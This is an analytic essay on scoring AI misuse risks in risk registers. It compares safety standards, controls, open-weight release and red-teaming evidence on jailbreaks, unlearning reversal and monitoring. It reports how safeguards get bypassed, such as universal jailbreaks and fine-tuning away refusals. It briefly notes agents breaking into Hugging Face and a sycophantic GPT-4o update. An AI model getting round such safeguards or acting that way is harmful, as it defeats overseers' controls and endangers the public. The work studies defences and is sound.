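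Under the FMEA rule, a severity rating can fall only if the design changes, but not every design change lowers it. A developer therefore can't justify a lower rating just by pointing out that adding a filter is a design change. A note to the severity table gives seat belts as an example of a design revision that does lower severity, because they make a crash less harmful to the people in the car, though they don't prevent it.

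The main international standard for medical devices is ISO 14971. ISO's official guidance on applying it, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), tells manufacturers to analyse probability and severity separately, and adds that severity levels "should not include any element of probability". In its example, a wire inside a device is damaged. A user is exposed to live voltage if the insulation cracks (a probability of 0.01) and falls off (0.10), the user switches the device on in a way that makes the wire live (0.10), and the user then opens the cover (0.10). The combined probability is one in 100,000. If that happens, the probability of discomfort is 0.10, of a burn 0.01 and of death 0.001, so the overall probability of death is one in 100 million.

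A cover that is harder to open would lower all three of those overall chances, but death would keep its severity rating. Running the device below 42 volts is different because the guidance lists low voltage among the ways to reduce severity. In general, the guidance allows an inherently safe design to reduce either probability or severity. It describes protective measures, such as guards, cut-off valves and alarms, only as ways to stop a hazardous situation from arising or from leading to harm. A filter belongs in this group. Lower down the list, however, the guidance includes instructions that reduce severity, such as telling people to rinse off a hazardous substance immediately.

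Under a stricter rule in the same guidance, manufacturers should evaluate risks on severity alone when nobody can estimate their probability, as with software failure or sabotage. The rule would matter for row A because deliberate misuse is closer to sabotage than to a worn wire, and N and a are mostly guesswork. An assessor who followed it would leave the likelihood column blank and treat row A as a 5 with or without a filter.

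The American military's standard, MIL-STD-882E, has no rule that only a design change can reduce severity, though it is often grouped with these standards. *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), as it is titled, lets engineers claim a reduction in severity or probability from added devices as well as design changes. It ranks measures by preference, from eliminating the hazard down to signs, training and protective equipment. To lower the severity rating, a program still has to show that the particular device reduces severity, which it can't do for a device that only prevents the accident.

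The standard's lowest probability level, "Eliminated", is only for hazards that are no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never get a hazard to that level, however good they are. A filter couldn't either, since the model behind it can still do what it could do before. On the standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic hazard (one that could kill somebody, for example) is rated Medium even at the "Improbable" level, which generally means less than one in a million, and it can only get below Medium by being eliminated. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended version of the same standard.

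### When a filter makes a risk look solved

In a busy organisation, someone writes "filter in place" in the controls column of row A, lowers both scores, and marks the row "solved". Sometimes the pressure to do this comes from safety staff. A reader commenting on Bell's *Mythbusting*, an article for health and safety professionals, described reducing the risk of electrocution from 25,000-volt cables on a large infrastructure contract. The contract's safety department refused to sign off the assessment until the severity score came down as well, although touching the cable would have been just as deadly.

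Once row A is considered solved, a committee that reviews only the highest residual scores won't see it again, so nobody asks whether the original reasoning still holds.

Funding for responding to the event tends to be cut next, because it is hard to justify a plan for something the register treats as finished. In the worked example, a company that relied on the 95% filter and cancelled its response plan would have a 39% chance of needing the plan within a year and a 92% chance within five. With the 99.9% filter, the five-year figure is about 5%, which is still high for an event that kills 1,000 people. A lower impact score in the register makes the case for that spending look weaker, which is the main practical reason to get the score right.

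The filter can also get worse without anyone noticing, while the risk register still lists it as in place. A developer might loosen it because it blocks too many innocent questions, attackers might learn how to get past it, or a new product might connect to the model in a way that bypasses it. The medical device guidance similarly warns that a software change made to control one risk can unintentionally undermine the control for another. Suppose the share of attempts that get through the filter rises from 5% to 20%. The expected number of events then rises from 0.5 to 2 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year rises from 39% to 86%.

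For rare events, incidents come too late to serve as a warning that a filter isn't working. In the earlier case of three serious attempts a year, a 95% filter reduces the rate from one event in about 33 years to one in about 670 years. If that filter failed completely, the company would still have roughly a 74% chance of getting through the next ten years without an incident. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that such a filter works, so the company has to test it.

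ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check both that a control is in place and that it is effective. "Filter in place" records only the first check. A more useful entry would give the filter's failure rate in its latest test, the date of that test and the changes that would call for a new one. MIL-STD-882E similarly requires its hazard log to include the initial risk, the target risk, the chosen measures and the evidence that they worked.

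Google considers safeguards against misuse adequate when the evidence suggests that they have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" from a release to an acceptable level. Its residual risk assessment can also take into account how likely people are to circumvent or deactivate the safeguards, and what would happen if they did. Google says it may update the assessment after release based on incidents and other monitoring. This approach rightly treats p as a number that can change after release, although the wording leaves Google a lot of discretion over what counts as acceptable.

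Bell argues that a flat ban on lowering severity leaves some risks permanently on a "worry list", which can make staff numb to high scores and take time away from problems they could fix. This is a fair point, and a register with forty permanent 5s in the impact column wouldn't be much use. The remedy is to be clear about what the review is for. For Row A, someone needs to report at each meeting whether the filter still stops what it stopped last time, without debating again how bad mass harm would be.

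### When the rule holds

Bell's larger complaint is that many safety departments take it as given that severity can't be reduced. He gives three counterexamples. A metalworking firm found that a much weaker bleach cleaned its products just as well, so splashes on the skin did less harm. Soundproofing a noisy motor, along with steps such as keeping long jobs away from it, limits how much hearing workers could lose. A net under a building site doesn't stop people falling, but it makes their injuries much less severe.

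Some of Bell's readers disagreed. One argued that the net reduces likelihood, because the event that injures people is hitting the ground, and the net makes that rarer. Bell treats the fall itself as the event. Both are right, given the event each chose. If the event is "a worker falls", the net acts after it and lowers the impact. If the event is "a worker hits the ground", the net acts before it and lowers the likelihood. The assessor has to choose one event and keep it, or the net may be counted as lowering both likelihood and impact.

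The choice of event matters for filters too. If row A's event were "a user asks the model for help with mass harm", the filter would act after the event and could count as reducing its consequences. Few people would choose that event for a release decision, since asking does no harm in itself. But a developer that scored the request in the inherent column and the attack in the residual column would be scoring two different events, so comparing the scores would be meaningless.

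Each row also has to cover only one kind of event. Suppose a row called "misuse" covers ten incidents a year, of which one kills 1,000 people and nine kill 10 each. The average is 109 deaths per incident. A filter that prevents 90% of the large attacks and none of the small ones lowers the average to about 21, but only because large attacks are now rarer. Each incident that still happens is as harmful as before. The average could also rise, if the filter mostly stopped amateurs and the people who got past it were the ones able to do the most damage. If large and small attacks have separate rows, the filter lowers the likelihood of large attacks and leaves the impact in both rows unchanged.

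Finally, the rule assumes harm that doesn't come in degrees. A filter might block only some answers, leaving an attacker with a cruder weapon that kills fewer people. If the event is "a user causes mass harm", which could mean fifty deaths or fifty thousand, leaving the impact score unchanged would then be wrong. If the event is "an attack with the model's help kills at least 1,000 people", it either happens or it doesn't, so the cruder weapon lowers its likelihood instead.

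## Which controls do lower impact?

A control lowers impact if it reduces the harm done when the event still happens. For row A, the assessor supposes that somebody has caused mass harm with the model's help and asks whether the control reduced the number of deaths. Like the filter, refusal training and user identity checks fail this test.

Like the filter, most standard safeguards against misuse mainly reduce the number of attempts that succeed. Google lists safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection and patching, user verification, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. User verification, for example, probably deters people who don't want to identify themselves before asking about pathogens. It may also help the police find an attacker afterwards, which could prevent a second attack but wouldn't reduce the harm from the first.

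### Controls that limit the damage

Controls on impact are easier to find for AI agents, which are systems that take actions themselves, such as running commands or editing files. Suppose a company's agent manages customer records, and row C of the register is "the agent wrongly deletes customer records". The damage is roughly:

records lost = deletions per minute × minutes until somebody stops the agent

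An agent can't delete more records than it can reach. In a hypothetical case, an agent that can reach a million records deletes 100 a minute for eight hours before anyone notices, for a total of 48,000.

| Control | Records lost |
|---|---|
| None | 48,000 |
| The agent can reach only one database of 5,000 records | 5,000 |
| A rate limit of 10 deletions a minute | 4,800 |
| Staff notice and stop the agent within 30 minutes | 3,000 |
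| The rate limit and the 30-minute shutdown together | 300 |

These controls lower the impact score but not the likelihood score, because they don't make the agent less likely to start deleting. Better training of the agent would lower the likelihood score instead. Backups also lower impact, if someone has checked that they work.

The same controls lower impact much less for row A. A limit of a thousand messages a day doesn't hinder an attacker who needs ten good answers, and shutting the account after the attacker has those answers is too late.

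A staged rollout, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else, can lower either likelihood or impact. If a fault deletes the records of every customer who has the agent, releasing it to 1% of customers first cuts the damage to about 1% of what a full release would cause. For row A, a small first stage lowers likelihood because fewer people might attempt an attack, but one attacker among the early users could still do as much harm as one among millions.

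For mass harm, people other than the AI developer run most of the controls that lower impact. Hospitals can stock antidotes, and software makers can prepare patches. Google's framework shows how much the usefulness of such controls varies between domains. It recommends the same level of security for model weights at its CBRN and cyber thresholds, but for different reasons. In cyber, Google thinks automated defence and social adaptation could soften the effects of a theft, so stronger security is probably not worthwhile. In CBRN, it warns that defences against some threats are hard to build and a leak could be highly damaging, but it recommends the same level because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

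A developer should be careful about lowering a residual score because of outside responses. A patch lowers the likelihood of an attack on the computers that already have it, and it lowers the impact if people install it while an attack is spreading, but it does neither if nobody has installed it. A vaccine that scientists could probably develop within a year belongs in the response plan, but it doesn't justify a lower residual score today.

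### Alignment, security and monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sorts safeguards in much the same way. The company published it in August, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and it paused some training. It describes three safeguards. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, reduces the likelihood of harmful or unauthorised actions. Security limits what a system can access or affect. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour and lets staff respond.

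Alignment is easy to classify as a control on likelihood. OpenAI says it is training models to be more honest about their actions, and is improving the reward models that score behaviour during training to catch more unsafe conduct.

Security controls are harder to classify because they can lower either impact or likelihood, depending on the event in the register. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, and has designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. If the event is "an agent acts outside its instructions", these controls limit the damage and so lower impact. If the event is "an agent breaks into another company", they help prevent it and so lower likelihood. The assessor has to pick one event and use it throughout.

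The faster monitoring is, the more it lowers impact. OpenAI runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Up to an hour could pass before the pause. In row C, pausing after an hour would limit the loss to 6,000 deleted records instead of 48,000. An agent that copies a password and sends it out needs only seconds, so monitoring at this speed would lower the impact only by giving staff time to change the password before anyone used it.

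The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power OpenAI uses to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *path to astra*, which covers the release of its Astra model, describes rapid detection and containment of misaligned actions as a second layer of defence in case alignment fails. This is sensible as long as the layers fail independently. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the guarding model shares a flaw with the model it guards, alignment and monitoring could fail in the same incident, and an assessor who had lowered both scores would be wrong about both.

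### Spam, fraud and other harm that adds up

Spam looks like a clear counterexample to the rule that a filter lowers only likelihood, because its harm is usually judged in total. If a filter stops 90% of the scams that people run with a model's help, the public loses about a tenth as much money to them, and it would be odd to score the impact as unchanged.

Whether the impact has changed depends on what the row in the risk register describes. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals would carry out 100,000 scams a year with an unfiltered model, each costing the victim $100, and that a filter stops 90% of them.

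If the row is "a user defrauds somebody with the model's help", it describes one scam, so the impact is $100 with or without the filter. The likelihood score is also 5 in both cases, because the 10,000 scams a year that remain with the filter are still far more than "frequent" requires. The filter changes neither score, even though it saves the public $9 million.

If the row is "a year of fraud with the model's help", the event is certain with or without the filter. The filter cuts the loss from $10 million to $1 million, so this time the impact score can fall. Both rows have the same expected loss, but only the yearly row shows the filter's benefit, so it is better for fraud.

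An assessor might then want to rewrite row A as "a year of mass-harm attacks" and lower its impact too. To see when that is fair, take the years in which at least one event happens and ask how much harm they contain on average. If events are independent, with an average of λ a year and a harm of S each, the answer is:

average harm in a year with any events = S × λ / (1 − e^−λ)

The table applies this to the scams and to the two versions of row A from the previous section, with 1,000 deaths per attack and a filter that stops 95% of attempts.

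| Case | Events a year, without and with the filter | Average harm in a year with any events |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100,000, then 10,000 | $10 million, then $1 million |
| Row A with 1,000 serious attempts a year | 10, then 0.5 | 10,000 deaths, then about 1,270 |
| Row A with three serious attempts a year | 0.03, then 0.0015 | About 1,015 deaths, then about 1,001 |

A filter can't reduce the harm in a bad year below that of one event. Scams are so numerous and so small that this limit doesn't matter, and the filter reduces every year's harm in proportion. With three serious attempts a year, nearly every bad year already has exactly one attack, so the filter lowers only the likelihood of a bad year. In the middle case, the filter makes a bad year much less bad, but 1,270 deaths would still score 5 on Curtis and Carey's scale.

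The objection is therefore correct for small, common harms such as spam, fraud and abusive images. For rare and severe harms, the rule still holds when harm is counted per year rather than per event.

Partial technical help also varies in degree. Scoring different sizes of harm in separate rows, similar to Google's two CBRN levels, handles this reasonably well. However, a filter that turns some severe attacks into lesser ones could lower the likelihood in the severe row while raising it in the lesser row. Assessors who score only the severe row will miss the increase.

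### Changing what the model can do

Some controls change the model itself. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make a trained model forget it (unlearning). In the formula for row A, these controls lower *a*, the share of attempts that would succeed without a filter. They may also leave an attacker with a cruder weapon.

Removing dangerous training data changes the model, so its old inherent score no longer applies and the developer has to test it again. If the new tests show that the model is less capable, the lower inherent score already includes the benefit of removing the data. An assessor who also lowers the residual score by listing "dangerous data removed" as a control counts that benefit twice.

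The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours removing data over unlearning, though neither is secure against someone who has the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The stronger filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training set. In the last phase of training, the weaker filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in their other abilities.

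The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

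Unlearning has a poor record by comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent attackers have undone even the best methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects restored most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning was supposed to have removed from a model. The survey cites the conclusion that such methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. Testing an unlearned model can therefore produce an inherent score in the register that is far too low, unless the testers also try to restore the knowledge.

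Two studies on small models suggest that developers could do better than O'Brien and colleagues did. Both use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo the token removal as to undo a leading unlearning method.
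- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents and then used some of them in reverse. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The loss in general ability was small.

A small number can still be small after a twentyfold increase. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty books.

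In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to three billion parameters on protein sequences that excluded all viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed almost all of the gap and cost no more than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

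That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and much of the disagreement about filtering is about this assumption. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more, but they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The harmless stand-in questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences, however, are mostly public. Filtering is therefore likely to protect best where the dangerous knowledge is scarce, and very little where anyone can download it.

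Filtering also fails when a model can get the knowledge from another source. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. An agent that can search the web could find such a passage itself. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's handling of harmful text, stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

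The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data works better for removing broad fields of knowledge than narrow behaviours. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that models still produced some unsafe images after training on data with none that the researchers' labelling tool could detect. Later fine-tuning on safe images made the problem worse. Filtering mistakes are also expensive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experiments with training data are costly and slow to give feedback, and a developer who discovers at the end of a training run that the filter missed something may have to start again.

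Removing a subject from a model's training data takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by training a model with separate modules for different subjects. Text on virology mainly updates one module, text on cybersecurity mainly updates another, and the developer can switch a module off to remove its subject. One training run produced five versions of the model with about a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module off behaved much like one that had never seen the data, and it resisted limited fine-tuning about as well. Each combination of modules needs its own inherent risk score, since a model with virology switched on poses a different risk from one without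 it.

All these models are far smaller than the ones companies now release. OpenAI also filtered the training data of its much larger gpt-oss models, and Casper and colleagues interpret worst-case tests of those models as a sign that the filtering did not work. They caution that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why.

### What happens when the weights are public

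An open-weight release undoes most of the controls described so far. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers without the filter. Refusal training is also easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed it from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200.

Suppose that *r* is the share of serious attackers who use a copy without the filter. The chance that the filter fails to stop an attempt then rises from *p* to:

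r + (1 − r) × p

In the example with 1,000 attempts a year and a 95% filter, *p* is 0.05 and the model contributes to 0.5 events a year. If one attacker in ten uses an unfiltered copy, that rises to 1.45. If eight in ten do, it rises to 8.1, close to the 10 events with no filter. Residual risk moves back towards inherent risk as unfiltered copies spread. It can exceed the inherent score if the assessors measured the model as released rather than after worst-case fine-tuning.

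Releasing a model's weights also removes the developer's controls on impact. The developer can no longer close accounts, limit usage rates or monitor activity. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, so it restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Tse and colleagues add that users can strip out the labels that mark text or images as AI-generated, which makes fraud and propaganda harder to trace. Developers can publish a corrected version of an open model, but nobody has to install it.

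Because of this, Tse and colleagues want the capability thresholds that trigger extra caution to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, starting with access through the developer's own servers, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change course. The developer can release the weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public.

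More access does not raise every risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* that as models become more open, the risk of malicious use rises, while the risk of reinforcing social bias goes up and down. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

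They also point out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so for now only fairly well-resourced groups can carry out the worst misuse. This lowers *r* until one such group publishes a ready-to-run version.

#### The case for releasing anyway

Supporters of open release have two main replies. One is that the benefits are large. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the model's internals, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt the model themselves. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is partly the work of the open-weight developer Z.ai, think such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Google likewise allows itself weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

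These benefits can justify accepting a high score, but they don't lower it. Reducing row A from 5 to 3 because the model helps hospitals hides the full risk from the people deciding whether to accept it. Defensive uses are an exception. If open weights help security teams find and patch flaws faster, they reduce the likelihood or impact of cyber attacks, so the cyber score can be lowered as far as the evidence supports.

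The other reply is that refusing to release a model changes little if attackers can already download one just as capable. Google accepts a version of this argument for its own releases. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act.

The argument is sound for total harm in the world, but row A counts only harm done with this model's help. Attackers who switch from an older open model to the new one raise row A's score, but they cause no extra deaths unless the new model makes them more successful. This is another reason to report absolute risk alongside marginal risk, as Wallace and colleagues advised.

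### The controls side by side

The table groups the controls by what they change for a single event and shows what remains of each once the weights are public.

| Control | Likelihood | Impact | Capability | After open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Lower | Same | Same | Cheap to remove |
| Filter | Lower | Same for one event; lower for a year of small, common harms | Same | Users can leave it out |
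| User verification | Lower | Same | Same | Gone |
| Alignment training | Lower | Same | Same | Fine-tuning can undo it |
| Limits on what an agent can reach | Lower if the harm lies outside the limits | Lower if the harm lies inside them | Same | Up to each user |
| Rate limits | Mostly the same | Lower where harm builds up over time | Same | Gone |
| Staged rollout | Lower, with fewer possible attackers | Lower for faults that hit every user at once | Same | Over |
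| Fast detection and shutdown | Mostly the same | Lower if the harm is slower than the response | Same | Gone |
| Patches | Lower if installed before an attack | Lower if installed during one | Same | Still works |
| Medical countermeasures | Mostly the same | Lower | Same | Still works |
| Removing dangerous training data | Lower | Lower where harm comes in degrees | Lower; test again | Lasts until someone retrains the model on the missing data |
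| Unlearning | Lower | Lower where harm comes in degrees | Appears lower; test again after fine-tuning | A little fine-tuning undoes most of it |

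## How much do safeguards lower likelihood in tests?

The table above shows which safeguards lower likelihood, but not by how much. Developers and government testers have published a good deal of evidence on filters since early 2025. Most of it comes from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a pair of classifiers at Anthropic, one that reads users' requests and one that reads the model's answers as it writes them. The researchers wrote rules about allowed and forbidden content, which might allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. They then had a model generate training examples from the rules.

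Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nine got more than six answers at that standard. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a block rate depends on which questions the testers pick.

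The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Any filter can reach a high block rate by refusing almost everything, so a block rate means little without knowing the share of harmless requests it refuses.

The researchers then trained a less restrictive version to block information about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post about the same work, gives the results on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%, about a twentyfold reduction. The refusal rate on ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power.

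In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. It was also easier because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

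### What has happened to the classifiers since

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept attacking the first generation of classifiers and compared it with three newer designs. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
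|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the production version, a detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover and was not universal.

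The table shows a clear improvement in cost, but the evidence on safety is weaker because the counts are so small. If the production version had been as easy to break as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been as easy to break as either of the other two designs, the chance of finding one or none would have been close to 50%. These figures assume that discoveries are independent. The researchers also changed the target questions and the payments between some of the tests.

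Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. The paid red teamers did not find one in the design with two classifiers in sequence, but according to a footnote in the paper, outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own first-generation system, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

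### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks developers' safeguards with the developers' cooperation and reports how long its experts need to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By then, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried.

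The time needed to find jailbreaks had grown, however. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Safeguards improved much more slowly outside biology, at some developers, and for open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

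OpenAI published the results of two 2026 cybersecurity tests in its system cards. In April, it reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside red teamers, but nobody outside the company had confirmed that it stopped the universal jailbreak.

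OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers the next set of tests. In each round, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks every time, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. UK AISI had help that real attackers wouldn't have, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers.

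OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips. The best universal jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. The 0% applies only to that attack, so UK AISI's results are a better guide to what a new attacker might find.

| Test | Topic | Effort | Result |
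|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype | CBRN | About 4,700 hours, 183 people | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo | Chemical weapons | About 3,700 hours, 339 people | One universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, older of two models | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, newer of two models | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's production version | CBRN | About 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, not universal |
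| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The hours in this table are not all comparable. Anthropic's figures add up the time of many people, most of whom failed, while UK AISI's count the time of specialists. The topic matters too. UK AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block where the same requests have few harmless uses. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, so a strict filter hinders legitimate work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI chose to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before, and it lets users retry blocked requests on a weaker model. An assessor shouldn't use a miss rate measured on biology to score the risk of cyber attacks.

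### From a block rate to a likelihood

A block rate describes single tries, and attackers can try again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of getting through at least once.

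| Chance that one try succeeds | 10 tries | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a success in 50 tries below 5%, the filter could miss no more than about one request in 1,000. In the events-per-year formula, p is the chance that an attacker succeeds across all their tries. If each attacker made 50 independent tries, an assessor who used the 5% for a single request as p would understate the frequency by a factor of about 18.

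One person's tries are rarely independent, though. At the other extreme, one attacker in twenty has a method that always works and the other nineteen always fail. The average success rate is still 5%, but extra tries don't help anyone, so a randomly chosen attacker's chance of success is still 5% after 50 tries. The attacker with the method can get an answer to every question. A measured rate of 5% fits both cases, so the average alone can't show which is closer to the truth. Anthropic's 4.4% is also an average, over prompts of very different quality. About 440 of the 10,000 prompts got through, and an attacker who knew which ones would probably do far better than 4.4%.

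### Worst-case results over a budget of attempts

Some laboratories now report how well a model resists a given number of attempts to get unsafe help from it. In the test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives unsafe help in none of them. OpenAI used the same measure for GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models.

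Passing a model only if every attempt within a budget fails fits how attackers work, since they need only one success and can discard their failures. An average success rate makes safeguards look stronger because it includes the clumsy attempts they stopped. Testing at several budgets also measures the effect of repetition directly, without assuming that attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the model would pass 95% of the time at a budget of 10 attempts and 61% at 100. If the measured pass rate falls more slowly than that, many of the attempts are failing for the same reasons.

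A high budget also magnifies grading errors. If the automatic grader wrongly marks one safe answer in a thousand as unsafe, a perfect model would still fail about 10% of the time at a budget of 100. OpenAI warns that results vary more at high budgets because both the model and the grader have to be right every time. These tests also attack the model without the classifiers around it, so a register that covers the whole system can't use their results as its residual likelihood.

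### Universal jailbreaks

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the chance p of getting past the safeguards rises from small to large for everyone who has the jailbreak, as if they had each downloaded the model without its filter.

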